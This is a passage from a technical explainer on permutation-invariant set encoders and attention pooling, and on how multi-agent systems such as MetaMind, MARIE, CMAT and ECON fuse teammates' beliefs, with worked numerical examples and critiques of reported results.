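Listing the robots as C, A, B reorders the rows of the table, but every robot keeps its weight and the summary is still (0.845, 0.578). The same holds for the other four orders.

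The query determines how much weight each robot gets in this average. A query of (0, 0) gives every robot the same score, so the summary is the plain mean, (0.667, 0.667). A query of (10, 0) leaves B with almost no weight and gives (1.000, 0.500), the average of A and C.

Now suppose the network also adds a position vector to each row, (1, 0) for the first row and (0, 0) for the other two. In the order A, B, C, robot A's vector becomes (2, 0). The scores are 2, 0 and 1, the weights are 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245, and the summary is (1.575, 0.335). In the order B, A, C, robot B's vector becomes (1, 1), all three scores are 1, and the summary is (1.000, 0.667). The robots hold the same beliefs in both cases, but later layers receive different summaries.

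### The Set Transformer's blocks

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Set Transformer*, combined these operations into the blocks that many later systems use. Their basic unit is the multihead attention block, or MAB. It takes two sets of vectors, $X$ and $Y$, and updates each vector in $X$ using information from $Y$:

$$H = \text{LayerNorm}\big(X + \text{Multihead}(X, Y, Y)\big), \qquad \text{MAB}(X, Y) = \text{LayerNorm}\big(H + \text{rFF}(H)\big).$$

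Here $\text{Multihead}(X, Y, Y)$ is attention with several heads, in which $X$ supplies the queries and $Y$ supplies the keys and values. The block adds the result to $X$, so the original vectors are not lost. LayerNorm rescales the numbers within each row, and rFF is a small feed-forward network applied to each row separately with the same weights. These extra steps never mix rows, so they do not affect the equivariance proof.

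The set attention block is self-attention in this form:

$$\text{SAB}(X) = \text{MAB}(X, X).$$

One block compares the agents in pairs, and a second block works with vectors that already contain the results of those comparisons, so a stack of blocks can represent relations among three or more agents. The price is $N^2$ scores in every block. The induced set attention block reduces this cost with $m$ learned vectors $I$, called inducing points, which belong to the network and not to the input:

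$$H = \text{MAB}(I, X), \qquad \text{ISAB}_m(X) = \text{MAB}(X, H).$$

In the first step, the inducing points attend to the agents. Their outputs $H$ do not depend on the agents' order, for the same reason as in attention pooling. In the second step, each agent attends to $H$, so the output again has one row per agent and the block is equivariant.

Each of the two steps needs $N \times m$ scores, so the number of scores grows in proportion to $N$ rather than $N^2$. With 16 inducing points and 1,000 agents, the induced block computes 32,000 scores per head, compared with a million for full self-attention. For three robots, full self-attention computes nine scores and the induced block computes 96. The induced block computes fewer scores only when $N$ is larger than $2m$.

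Inducing points may also improve accuracy. *NMRTrans* reports that a plain transformer without position information identified 33.4% of molecules correctly from their NMR spectra on the first attempt, and that replacing its attention with induced blocks raised this to 41.1%. Both versions are equivariant, so symmetry cannot explain the gain. The paper's explanation is that passing all information through a few inducing points filters out spurious relations between pairs of peaks.

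The last block is pooling by multihead attention, which uses $k$ learned seed vectors $S$ as queries:

$$\text{PMA}_k(Z) = \text{MAB}(S, \text{rFF}(Z)).$$

With $k = 1$ this is attention pooling with the surrounding steps of the MAB, and the output is a single vector. With more seeds it is a fixed number of vectors, and Lee and colleagues then add a set attention block so that these vectors can take account of one another. Pooling computes $kN$ scores. The complete network with two self-attention layers is

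$$\text{summary} = \text{rFF}\big(\text{SAB}(\text{PMA}_k(\text{SAB}(\text{SAB}(X))))\big).$$

The hidden-state predictor in *Structural Inference under Hidden Agents* (2026) uses set attention blocks and seed-vector pooling, with structural biases added to the attention.

Some networks have no separate pooling block. *OR-Transformer* (2026) describes a controller for up to 1,024 inventory items that share a fixed ordering cost. Each item has its own vector, and one extra vector represents the state as a whole. The network uses no position vectors or item numbers, so permuting the items leaves the estimated value and the probability of placing an order unchanged, and permutes the quantities to buy in the same way. A team of robots also needs an invariant value and equivariant actions.

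### The original tests

Lee and colleagues measured separately how much self-attention and attention pooling contribute. In the simplest task, the network received between one and ten numbers from 0 to 100 and had to return the largest. The average error was 2.13 with mean pooling, 1.90 with sum pooling, and 0.136 with maximum pooling, which almost solves the task by itself. Self-attention with attention pooling came close to maximum pooling, at 0.209, so its learned weights can pick out a single important element when the task requires it.

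Two harder tasks separate the contributions. In one, the network received six to ten images of handwritten characters and had to count the different characters. None of the test characters had appeared in training. In the other, it received 100 to 500 images from four classes and had to describe the clusters. The clustering score is 1 for a perfect match with the true classes and about 0 for random guessing.

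| Encoder | Pooling | Counting accuracy | Clustering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each image separately | Mean | 0.438 | 0.559 |
| Each image separately | Attention | 0.457 | 0.761 |
| Self-attention | Mean | 0.566 | 0.583 |
| Self-attention | Attention | 0.604 | 0.902 |

The supplement gives 0.462 instead of 0.457 for counting with attention pooling alone, a difference too small to matter here. Self-attention accounted for most of the improvement in counting, where the network has to detect that two images show the same character. Attention pooling accounted for most of the improvement in clustering, because it had one seed for each of the four clusters, while mean pooling had to fit all four into one vector.

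The counting task is the closer match to belief fusion. Detecting that two images show the same character is much like detecting that B and C are reporting the same sensor reading. A network that processes each report separately before averaging has little chance of detecting this repetition. Even the best network miscounted about 40% of the time, but it had to compare unfamiliar handwriting. Comparing explicit identifiers for the readings should be much easier.

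Attention pooling did not always outperform maximum pooling. In classifying three-dimensional objects from points on their surface, it scored higher with 100 points (0.845 against 0.827) but lower with 5,000 (0.878 against 0.904). Both networks used induced attention blocks in the encoder. Lee and colleagues suggest that complex interactions matter less in a large set because it already contains enough information. That would explain why the advantage disappears, but it less clearly explains why attention pooling falls behind. A later section discusses how attention weights behave in large sets.

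Lee and colleagues also state that the Set Transformer can approximate any permutation-invariant function, but their proof applies to a modified network. The proof switches off the encoder's attention and turns attention pooling into a sum, as in Deep Sets. It uses a seed vector of zeros, which weights every element equally. Softmax would then give the mean, so the proof replaces it with a function that gives every element a weight of 1. The theorem therefore does not cover the softmax version they tested, and a later section shows what a softmax average cannot represent.

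### Absent agents and the empty set

In principle a set encoder accepts any number of agents, but software usually processes many examples at once in arrays of a fixed shape. A team of three in an array built for eight leaves five rows to fill. Messages can also fail to arrive. In both cases the network has to ignore some rows, and it does this with a mask, a number $M_j$ that it adds to each score before the softmax:

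$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(s_j + M_j)}{\sum_l \exp(s_l + M_l)}, \qquad M_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if agent } j \text{ is present,} \\ -\infty & \text{if agent } j \text{ is absent.} \end{cases}$$

Because $\exp(-\infty) = 0$, an absent agent has a weight of exactly zero, and the other agents' weights are the same as if its row did not exist.

Empty rows filled with zeros still affect the summary. Each has a score of 0, and $\exp(0) = 1$, so it takes a share of the weight. In the worked example, one such row changes the summary from (0.845, 0.578) to (0.731, 0.500), and five change it to (0.475, 0.325). The beliefs of the same three robots would therefore seem weaker in an array built for eight than in one built for four. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) proves a bound on this kind of disturbance in language models, and the bound depends on the number of padding items and how high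 their scores are.

Every layer that attends to the agents needs the mask, because attention and feed-forward steps can turn an empty row of zeros in the first layer into meaningless numbers by the second. In an induced block, only the first step needs the mask, because in the second step the agents attend to the inducing points, which are always present.

*Semantic Communication for Distributed Spectrum Monitoring over Unreliable Links* (Lahoud and Khawam, 2026) describes a fusion module designed to handle missing reports. Four radio receivers at known positions in a square kilometre each compress what they pick up into 16 numbers and send them to a fusion node. The node has to estimate how many transmitters are active (one to three) and where they are. Each report is lost with probability $\varepsilon$. The node attaches the receiver's position to each report that arrives, passes the result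 through a shared network, and combines the outputs by masked attention pooling.

The weights add up to 1 whether one report arrives or four, so the pooled vector does not directly show how much evidence there was. Lahoud and Khawam therefore append the fraction of reports that arrived to the pooled vector, and the final network computes its estimate from both.

If no report arrives, every score is $-\infty$ and the softmax divides zero by zero. Lahoud and Khawam's program then gives all four receivers equal weight and sets their reports to zero. The summary depends only on the receivers' positions, so the network can only guess from its training. The probability of losing all the reports is $\varepsilon^N$. For four receivers, this is 6.25% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 65.6% at $\varepsilon = 0.9$. A robot that includes its own belief in the set never has this problem, because at least one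 row is always present. Otherwise, a designer could add a learned vector that the mask never removes.

A mask keeps missing reports out of the computation, but it does not train the network to make good estimates without them. Lahoud and Khawam trained two copies of their network with the same mask, one on complete sets of reports and the other with $\varepsilon$ varying between 0 and 0.5. The first copy was slightly better at locating transmitters when every report arrived, but its estimates got worse rapidly once reports went missing. The second remained good at counting transmitters over a much wider range of losses.

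### Slips that bring the order back

The proofs above apply to the formulas, but a program can depart from them in ways that are easy to miss. The most obvious is to keep the position vectors that transformer software often adds by default. Thakur and Singhal studied a policy of this kind for three agents in cooperative navigation. It adds two learned vectors to each agent's input, one for the agent's identity and one for its place in the list. They shuffled the list without changing the positions of the agents or landmarks, then put the outputs back in the original order to compare them. On average over three training runs, 49.8% of the agents' preferred actions changed.

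Position vectors can also lower accuracy when the input order carries no information. In *NMRTrans*, a plain transformer identified 27.3% of molecules on the first attempt with position information and 33.4% without it.

A network that started out as a language model can still depend on the order of its inputs after the position vectors are removed. Such models commonly use a causal mask, which lets each item attend only to itself and the items before it. In the worked example, if A comes first, it can attend only to itself, and its self-attention output is (1, 0). If A comes after B, its scores are 0 for B and 1 for itself, and the output is (0.731, 0.269). Many language models also rotate their queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention* (2026) identifies both mechanisms as ways the order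 of a list of options can affect a decision.

Training on shuffled lists makes the network less sensitive to order, but according to the same paper, order can still affect its output. Soelch and colleagues similarly describe a standard network trained on shuffled inputs as imitating invariance. It may behave well on orders and situations like those in training, but it isn't guaranteed to do so on others.

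An identity code breaks permutation invariance when it is tied to a row of the input rather than to an agent. For example, a code that marks whichever robot is in row 1 is effectively a position vector. A label such as "slow" preserves invariance because it moves with the robot when the rows are reordered. The receiver positions in Lahoud and Khawam's system also preserve it, since each one stays attached to its receiver's report.

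A less obvious version involves data about pairs of agents, such as who is in radio contact with whom. *From Mice to Trains* (Jedhoff, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) uses several set encoders to infer the properties of networks. Its Deep Sets version adds to each node's features that node's row of the contact matrix, where a 1 marks each connection. The paper states that this preserves invariance, but reordering the nodes also reorders the entries within each row.

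Suppose A and B are in contact and C is alone. In the order A, B, C, the rows are (0, 1, 0) for A, (1, 0, 0) for B and (0, 0, 0) for C. In the order A, C, B, A's row becomes (0, 0, 1) and the others stay the same. The sum is now over a different set of vectors, so the output can change even though the network of contacts hasn't. Jedhoff and colleagues avoid this problem in another encoder by using the contact matrix as an attention mask, so that each node attends only to itself and its neighbours. Reordering the nodes permutes the rows and columns of the mask in the same way as those of the score matrix, so the equivariance proof still holds.

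Padding can also make the output depend on input order if the mask is tied to row positions rather than to the data in the rows. If a program always treats the first three rows as present, reordering the rows may make it ignore a robot and read an empty row. *VAMP-Net* (2025), which describes a network for predicting drug resistance in tuberculosis from unordered sets of genetic variants, states that any reordering of the inputs must reorder the mask in the same way.

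A short test catches all of these slips. Run the network on $X$ and on $PX$, undo the reordering in the second output, and measure the difference, as Thakur and Singhal do with

$$E = \big\lVert P^{-1} f(PX) - f(X) \big\rVert^2.$$

For an invariant summary, the test compares $f(PX)$ with $f(X)$. In an equivariant or invariant network, the difference should be zero apart from rounding errors. The test should include inputs with absent agents in the middle of the list and check that extra padding does not change the output. It should also use trained or random weights, because a network whose position vectors all start at zero will pass before training and may fail afterwards.

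## Systems that fuse the beliefs of other agents

A set encoder needs one belief vector per agent, but teammates may not send theirs. In *MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026), each agent estimates its teammates' beliefs by watching what they do, then uses a transformer to fuse the estimates. The agents exchange no messages, and each runs its own fusion module while it acts.

MetaMind is a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will develop so that an agent can test plans before acting. It builds on TD-MPC2, a world model for single agents. An encoder turns the agent's observation and a learned goal vector $g$ into a belief vector $b_t$. Other networks take the belief vector, the goal and a candidate action, and predict the next belief vector, the reward and the value of what follows. To choose an action, the agent samples many short action sequences, scores them by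 their predicted rewards, shifts its sampling towards the best ones and repeats. It carries out the first action of the resulting sequence, then plans again.

The encoder receives only the current observation and the goal, so its belief vector contains less information than a belief state, which depends on everything the agent has observed.

### From actions back to beliefs

An agent has direct access to its own goal and belief vectors, so its own past supplies labelled examples of which beliefs lead to which actions. Wang and colleagues use these examples to train two inverse models. One estimates the goal from past actions, and the other estimates the belief from the current action and the estimated goal:

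$$\hat g_t = \Psi(a_{<t}, \hat g_{t-1}), \qquad \hat b_t = \Omega(a_t, \hat g_t).$$

Both models minimise their squared error against the true vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_t \Big( \lVert \hat g_t - g \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat b_t - b_t \rVert^2 \Big).$$

Estimating an agent's belief is difficult because different beliefs can lead to the same action. Robot A may go west because it sees a free landmark there, or because it sees that the eastern landmark is taken. The estimate that minimises squared error is an average of the two beliefs. A further loss penalises any difference between the agent's real action and the action its policy would produce from the estimated goal and belief. This rules out estimates that would have led A somewhere else, but it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations for going west.

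The agent then applies the same models to its teammates. When A sees C go west, it estimates the goal and belief that would have made A itself go west, then uses its forward model to predict C's next belief from that estimate. The estimate is accurate only to the extent that the two robots are alike.

Wang and colleagues prove a condition under which this method identifies a teammate's goal from a list of candidates. For each candidate, the agent predicts the teammate's actions and collects the prediction errors in a vector. Even the true goal produces some error, because the two agents differ. Let $\delta$ be an upper bound on the length of the true goal's error vector, and let $\gamma$ be the smallest distance between that vector and any wrong goal's. Every wrong goal's error vector then has a length of at least $\gamma - \delta$. If $\delta < \gamma/2$, this is more than $\delta$, so the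 candidate with the shortest error vector is the true goal.

The theorem covers goals but not beliefs, and it matters little in most of the test scenarios. The paper lists the number of goals for 12 of its 13 scenarios, and nine of those 12 have only one. With a single goal, an accurate goal estimate is the same at every step, so $\hat b_t$ depends only on the teammate's latest action. If a teammate has ten possible actions, the agent can infer at most ten different beliefs for it, although each belief vector has 128 entries.

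### Fusing the estimates

For each teammate $j$, agent $i$ joins the predicted next belief and the estimated goal into one vector, $x_j = [\tilde b_{t+1}^{(i,j)};\, \hat g_t^{(i,j)}]$. These vectors pass through several self-attention layers without position information. Attention pooling then averages the results:

$$z_i = \sum_j \beta_j\, u(x_j),$$

where $\beta_j$ is the softmax weight of teammate $j$, $x_j$ now stands for the output of the last attention layer, and $u$ is a small network that all teammates share. A final layer combines the average with the agent's own entry to give what Wang and colleagues call the collective belief:

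$$\mathcal{E}_i = \sigma\big([x_i;\, z_i]\, W_o + b_o\big).$$

Strictly speaking, the attention layers are permutation-equivariant, and only the pooling step makes the final output invariant. Their appendix describes the layers themselves as invariant, but it is correct about the final output.

The invariance applies only to the teammates. The agent's own entry has a separate place in the last formula, so exchanging A's entry with C's would change A's collective belief. This is appropriate because A uses the result to plan its own actions. The separate place also means that a team of three computes three collective beliefs, which may differ.

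### What the fusion target can teach

The fusion module trains on the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{col}} = \big\lVert \mathcal{E}_i\big(\{\tilde b_{t+1}^{(i,j)}, \hat g_t^{(i,j)}\}\big) - \text{sg}\big(b_{t+1}^{i}\big) \big\rVert^2.$$

The target $b_{t+1}^i$ is agent $i$'s own next belief vector, which encodes what the agent will observe one step later. The symbol sg, for stop-gradient, means that training adjusts the fusion module to match the target but does not change the target itself.

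The module can therefore learn how teammates are about to change what the agent observes. If A sees C walking towards a landmark in front of A, a summary that includes C's intention will predict A's next belief better, because C will soon occupy the landmark. The target also puts the collective belief in the same format as the agent's own beliefs, so the planner can use it in simulated futures.

But this target cannot train the module to keep facts that leave the agent's next observation unchanged. Suppose C's movements suggest that it has found a free landmark to the south, beyond A's sensor range. This would help A decide where to go, but A's next observation is the same with or without that landmark, so a module that discards the fact has the same loss as one that keeps it. Predicting the true state of the world, as Moreno and colleagues do in their belief training, would penalise discarding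 such facts.

A fusion module could also achieve a low loss by copying the agent's own entry and ignoring $z_i$. That entry contains the agent's prediction of its own next belief, which the forward model has already been trained to match to the target. If A's own prediction explains 95% of the variation in the target, the teammates' vectors can help only with the other 5%. That remainder may still matter, because Wang and colleagues first train the forward model in single-agent settings, where it cannot learn the effects of teammates.

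Finally, every input to the module comes from what agent $i$ has observed. Fusion can help it draw conclusions from C's behaviour, but it cannot supply a sensor reading that C has not shared, and if C is out of sight, there is no behaviour to interpret. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that planning becomes unreliable when relevant partners stay hidden, and suggest adding short messages for those cases. A good estimate of C's belief would be especially valuable then, because A cannot check C's position directly.

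### The StarCraft results

Wang and colleagues tested MetaMind on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which each agent controls one unit and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. They compared it with several other systems. MARIE is a world model that combines data from all agents during training (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024, *Decentralized Transformers with Centralized Aggregation are Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent World Models*). DCWMC is a decentralised world model whose agents send learned messages. MAPPO is a standard method with a central critic and no world model.

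The table gives win rates in percent after limited training, with standard deviations. In the battle names, s stands for stalkers, z for zealots and m for marines, so 3s_vs_5z is three stalkers against five zealots.

| Battle | MetaMind | MARIE | DCWMC | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 80.4 ± 7.3 | 72.4 ± 13.2 | 46.1 ± 12.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| 3s_vs_4z | 77.3 ± 9.3 | 71.2 ± 8.5 | 41.3 ± 17.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
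| 8m | 89.1 ± 7.7 | 84.1 ± 7.2 | 70.5 ± 12.8 | 69.4 ± 17.8 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 95.1 ± 2.1 | 97.3 ± 1.9 | 63.4 ± 9.0 | 6.8 ± 3.2 |
| 3m | 95.5 ± 3.1 | 96.2 ± 1.1 | 72.1 ± 10.7 | 82.3 ± 11.9 |

MetaMind beat DCWMC by a wide margin in every battle. It beat MARIE in nine of the 13 battles, by 0.9 to 8.0 percentage points. MARIE was ahead in the other four, which were all easy battles with two or three agents where both systems won more than 90% of the time.

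The lead over MARIE is hard to judge because the paper is unclear about how many times each system was trained. According to the caption of its results table, the figures average 100 random seeds, but the caption of the learning curves refers to 100 test episodes. With 100 independent training runs per system, the 8-point lead on 3s_vs_5z would have a standard error of about 1.5 points and would be convincing. With four runs, the standard error would be about 7.5 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance.

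MARIE's scores also vary widely between papers. Zhang and colleagues reported a median of 88.6% on 3s_vs_5z over four seeds, with the same amount of training. That is higher than MetaMind's 80.4%, although a standard deviation of 38.8 suggests that at least one run went badly. On a mixed battle called MMM, the rerun by Wang and colleagues gave the higher score instead, 83.2% compared with 25.0% in MARIE's own paper. Medians and means are not directly comparable, but gaps this large between two tests of the same system make a lead of a few points hard to interpret.

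The experiments in *MetaMind* cover win rates, planning horizons, changed teammates and model size. Neither the main text nor the appendices include an ablation of the fusion module, a test that removes or replaces only that component. The experiments therefore don't show that fusion causes the gains, which could come from the planner, the inverse models or TD-MPC2 itself. Setting $z_i$ to zero and leaving everything else in place would show whether the system uses the teammates' vectors at all. Replacing the learned weights with equal ones would show whether attention improves on a plain mean.

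### Changing one teammate

MetaMind and MARIE differed most when a teammate changed. For each battle, Wang and colleagues trained a population of agents, then replaced one member of a fully trained team with an agent from this population. The battle stayed the same, but the newcomer had learned different habits. The median win rate, averaged over eight battles, was 62.7% for MetaMind and 25.9% for MARIE. At the 25th percentile, the figures were 59.4% and 23.0%, so MetaMind's advantage did not come only from its best teams.

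This is better evidence for modelling teammates than the small leads in the standard battles. MARIE's agents act on their own observations and do not use the world model after training, so they have no separate way to interpret a newcomer's behaviour. DCWMC's messages became uninterpretable after the exchange because the sender and receiver had learned different codes.

However, Wang and colleagues let MetaMind fine-tune its inverse belief model on a short record of the new partner's actions, and they describe no corresponding step for MARIE, so some of the gap may come from this extra adaptation. The fusion module may also have helped, but this experiment also didn't test MetaMind without it.

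### Three other designs

MARIE, CMAT and ECON offer a useful contrast. *Bridging MARL to SARL* (Zhao, Gao and Li, 2026) describes CMAT, a central controller that gives all agents one shared "consensus" vector. *From Debate to Equilibrium* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes ECON, which coordinates a team of language models.

| System | What enters | How the system combines it | Effect of reordering the agents | What uses the result |
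|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | Beliefs inferred from teammates' actions | Self-attention, then a weighted average | None, for the order of teammates | The agent's own planner |
| MARIE | All agents' observations and actions | Attention that returns one vector per agent | Depends on how the system marks the agents | The world model, in training only |
| CMAT | All agents' observations | Self-attention, weighted averages, then repeated refinement | None on the shared vector | Every agent's action network |
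| ECON | Belief vectors of several language models | Attention without pooling | Reorders the output at best | A mixing network and a coordinator |

### MARIE: fusion inside the training simulator

Wang and colleagues cite MARIE as the source of their fusion approach, but the two modules do different jobs. MARIE first compresses each observation into a few discrete tokens. With 16 tokens per observation and one for the action, three agents produce 51 tokens and eight agents produce 136. A Perceiver, a transformer that uses a small set of queries to read a long input, turns this list into one vector per agent:

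$$(e_t^1, \dots, e_t^n) = f_\theta(\text{tokens of all } n \text{ agents}).$$

*Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (2025)* describes $e_t^i$ as information about the whole team from agent $i$'s perspective. MARIE adds $e_t^i$ to that agent's own sequence of tokens, and a transformer shared by all agents predicts the agent's next observation, its reward and whether its episode will continue. The agents then practise in battles simulated from these predictions, so they need fewer real ones.

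Symmetry is harder to achieve when the module produces one vector per agent. If the Perceiver used three fixed, learned queries and had no information about which tokens belong to which agent, its first output would be the same whichever robot came first in the list, so it could not represent that robot's perspective. Something has to tie each query to an agent. A position code would do this but would make the result depend on the order of the list. Computing each query from its agent's own data would also do this and would keep the module equivariant.

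MARIE and MetaMind both train their fusion modules to predict what each agent will observe next, but the modules' inputs are very different. During training, MARIE has every agent's real observation and action, so the fused vector can include facts that agent $i$ could not have observed. When the agents act, their policies use only their own observations, so fusion can influence them only through what they learned in the simulated battles.

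In an ablation by Zhang and colleagues, removing the fusion module made little difference with three agents but noticeably lowered the win rate in larger teams. They attribute the drop to each agent's observations depending more on what the others do in larger teams. Removing the module also removes all information about teammates, so the experiment shows that this information helps the predictions, but not that attention is the best way to combine it.

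A version of MARIE that models the whole team as one long sequence learned much less efficiently than the original with more than three agents. It also needed at least four times as many parameters and more than twice the computing time.

### CMAT: one shared consensus vector

CMAT assumes that a single controller receives every agent's observation, as a dispatcher might in a taxi fleet. This removes partial observability, so CMAT fuses observations rather than beliefs. Its architecture is still relevant because it computes one permutation-invariant summary for the team and uses it to choose every agent's action.

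Zhao and colleagues designed it as an alternative to the Multi-Agent Transformer, which chooses the agents' actions one at a time and can be sensitive to the order. They illustrate the problem with a game in which two agents each choose A or B. The team's reward is 1 if both choose A and 100 if both choose B. It is −100 if the first chooses B and the second A, and 0 if the first chooses A and the second B. If the second agent starts by choosing at random, the first agent gets an average reward of 0.5 for A and 0 for B, although B is part of the best plan. After a few early rewards of −100, the first agent can stop trying B before the second has learned to respond with B.

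CMAT avoids choosing actions in sequence. An encoder without position information produces an embedding $\hat o^i$ for each agent. A small network scores the embeddings, and a softmax over the agents turns the scores into several sets of weights. Each set gives a different weighted average, and another network compresses the averages into one vector, $e^0$, which the critic uses to estimate the team's value.

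A transformer decoder then refines it step by step:

$$e^k = \text{Decoder}(e^{k-1}, k), \qquad k = 1, \dots, m,$$

where $m$ is normally equal to the number of agents. A second pooling step combines $e^0, \dots, e^m$ into the consensus vector $c$, and each agent's action comes from $[\hat o^i; c]$. Reordering the agents leaves the value and $c$ unchanged and reorders the actions in the same way. The decoder does use position codes, but they mark the refinement step and not the agent, so they don't affect this symmetry.

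Zhao and colleagues argue for repeated refinement on the grounds that a good plan has to be consistent with the actions it leads to. They treat this as a fixed-point problem, in which the right consensus stays the same when the network updates it. If each update halves the remaining error, seven updates reduce it to below 1% of its starting value. If each update removes only a tenth of the remaining error, the same reduction takes 44 updates. The decoder reuses one set of weights for every update, whereas a standard encoder would need a new layer with its own weights each time. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that attention is not guaranteed to bring the updates closer to a fixed point.

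This argument also does not match the algorithm. In the argument, each update combines the agents' responses afresh, but the algorithm's decoder receives only the previous consensus vector and the step number. Any information about the team that the first pooling step loses is therefore missing from every later consensus. A later section covers the same paper's related proposition on the limits of mean pooling.

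The shared vector does not fully solve the two-agent game either. Zhao and colleagues argue that a loss of 100 lowers the probability of B only under the current consensus, leaving B likely under a better one. But the game has only one situation, so the network produces only one consensus vector at any time, and the loss makes B less likely under that vector. Training has to move the vector towards a better plan, and they do not claim that it always will. Because the consensus is deterministic, the agents make their random choices independently once $c$ is fixed, so they cannot use a shared random draw to choose between two joint plans.

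Zhao and colleagues tested CMAT on three hard StarCraft battles, three simulated robots with one agent per joint or limb, and three football exercises. They compared it with methods including the original Multi-Agent Transformer, a variant that learns the order of actions, and MAPPO. Over five random seeds, CMAT performed best in most of the nine tasks. After a further round of training that updated either the consensus or the action networks, it was best in all nine. The paper reports these results as learning curves, which don't show the full amount of training for the fine-tuned versions because those start from an already trained CMAT.

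The ablations give more direct evidence that the refinement steps help. One step per agent generally worked better than no steps, half as many or twice as many. Using only the last vector, $e^m$, instead of combining all the vectors also reduced performance in most tasks. These ablations change how CMAT processes the summary after the first pooling step, so they do not isolate the benefit of order-invariance. The comparisons with competitors do not isolate it either, because the competitors differ from CMAT in several other ways.

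### ECON: belief vectors for language models

In ECON, several language models answer a question independently, and a coordinator model combines their answers. Each answering model has a small belief network, which turns the model's history and current observation into a belief vector $b_i$. This vector determines the model's sampling temperature and repetition penalty. Xie and colleagues train only the networks around the language models and leave the language models' weights unchanged.

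A belief encoder combines the vectors using attention with several heads:

$$\mathbf{E} = \text{Concat}(\text{head}_1, \dots, \text{head}_H)\, W^O, \qquad \text{head}_h = \text{Attention}(W_h^Q \mathbf{b},\, W_h^K \mathbf{b},\, W_h^V \mathbf{b}).$$

Xie and colleagues call $\mathbf{E}$ a group-level representation, but their formula does not make it invariant. If $\mathbf{b}$ is a set of $N$ rows, the encoder is ordinary self-attention without pooling, which is only equivariant. If $\mathbf{b}$ is one long vector of $Nd$ numbers, as the paper's notation indicates, the encoder is generally not even equivariant, and it has the same problems with order and team size as a concatenated critic.

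The encoder's output goes to the coordinator and to a mixing network, which estimates the value of the whole team's choices during training. The system learns from rewards for correct and consistent answers, so the belief vectors have no direct target, such as the true state of the world, and are not guaranteed to represent probabilities.

Xie and colleagues tested ECON without the belief encoder on three sets of mathematics problems, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Accuracy fell by 3.4 to 8.8 percentage points. The largest drop was on GSM-Hard, a set of problems with large numbers, where the larger model's accuracy fell from 51.4% to 42.6%. The larger model's drop on the easier GSM8K set is less certain, because the ablation implies 96.7% for the full system but another table in the paper gives 92.7%. With the lower figure, removing the encoder would lower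 accuracy by 1.6 points instead of 5.6.

The encoder therefore seems to help, but the experiment does not compare it with an invariant encoder or a simple average. With one coordinator, adding more than four answering models barely raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of coordinating so many models. They divided nine models among three coordinators, with a central model above them, and reported an 18.1% improvement over three models with one coordinator. Because both the number of models and the structure of the team changed, this comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from dividing the models into groups.

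## How the fusion module is trained and which encoder works best

A fusion module has to learn from how well other networks perform when they use its summary of the team's beliefs. It cannot learn from examples of correct summaries, because nobody can specify in advance which numbers a good summary should contain. The three main training signals are reward, reconstruction of the input set, and prediction of a quantity needed for the task.

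### What each training signal preserves

When reward is the only training signal, reinforcement learning trains the fusion module together with the policy and critic. The encoder learns to keep information that helps the team earn more reward, but the signal is indirect. For example, if two robots go to the same landmark, the low reward does not show whether the summary lost C's belief or the policy misused it.

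Reconstruction adds a decoder that has to reproduce the whole input set from the summary. This needs no rewards or labels, but it pushes the encoder to keep everything that makes a large numerical difference to the set, useful or not. Task-specific prediction adds a small network that predicts something relevant to the decision, such as which landmark is free. The encoder then needs to keep only the information this prediction depends on. MetaMind's fusion loss is also a prediction loss, with the agent's own next belief vector as its target.

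Reconstruction and prediction usually serve as pretraining. Researchers then discard the extra network and connect the encoder to a policy. They either freeze the encoder's weights or fine-tune them with reinforcement learning.

A reconstruction loss must also ignore order. If the robots' distances are 3, 2 and 1 and the decoder returns 1, 2 and 3, the set is correct, but comparing the lists entry by entry gives a squared error of 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. One solution is to find the matching between the two sets that gives the smallest error, which takes extra computation. *Learning Permutation-invariant Macroscopic Dynamics* (2026) avoids matching by reconstructing the distribution of the elements instead of the elements. In *Universal Sample-Based Embeddings of Higher-Order Objects* (2026), the decoder similarly generates new samples from the distribution. The paper's encoder is designed to ignore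 the size of the set, which suits samples from a distribution but would discard the number of agents in a team.

### A controlled comparison

*Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Gupta, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) compared all three signals across several encoders. Each set in the paper is the belief state of a single agent, not a team of agents. It consists of weighted particles, each a possible hidden state. Most tasks use 100 particles.

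As in belief fusion, the encoder must turn an unordered set of vectors into a fixed-size input for a policy. However, each particle has only one or two coordinates, and all the particles describe one distribution. A team provides fewer, longer vectors, which may repeat the same evidence and change as the agents learn. The findings about what each signal preserves should therefore carry over to belief fusion better than the exact ranking of the encoders.

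The study has eight tasks. In every task, all the encoders receive beliefs from the same particle filter and train with the same settings of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each condition has five training runs with different random seeds. The nine encoders are:

- two sets of simple statistics, namely the mean and covariance, or the mean and higher moments;
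- four versions of features based on the cumulant-generating function, which describes the shape of a distribution;
- three learned set encoders, namely Deep Sets, PointNet (which pools with a maximum instead of a sum) and the Set Transformer.

The learned set encoders each have about 108,000 to 110,000 weights and produce 64 numbers. Gupta and colleagues also tested frame stacking, in which the policy receives a list of recent raw observations instead of a belief.

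The more successful cumulant features use the function's gradient. For a direction $t$, this is

$$\nabla K(t) = \sum_i \frac{w_i\, e^{t^\top x_i}}{\sum_l w_l\, e^{t^\top x_l}}\; x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is a particle and $w_i$ its weight. With equal weights, this is attention pooling with $t$ as the query and the particles as both keys and values, just as in the three-robot example of the section on set encoders. The study uses 64 of these directions.

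### Results with reward alone

The table gives success rates in percent for encoders trained from reward alone. For Beacon Sweep, it gives the percentage of beacons the agent reached. The gradient features shown are the version with learned directions.

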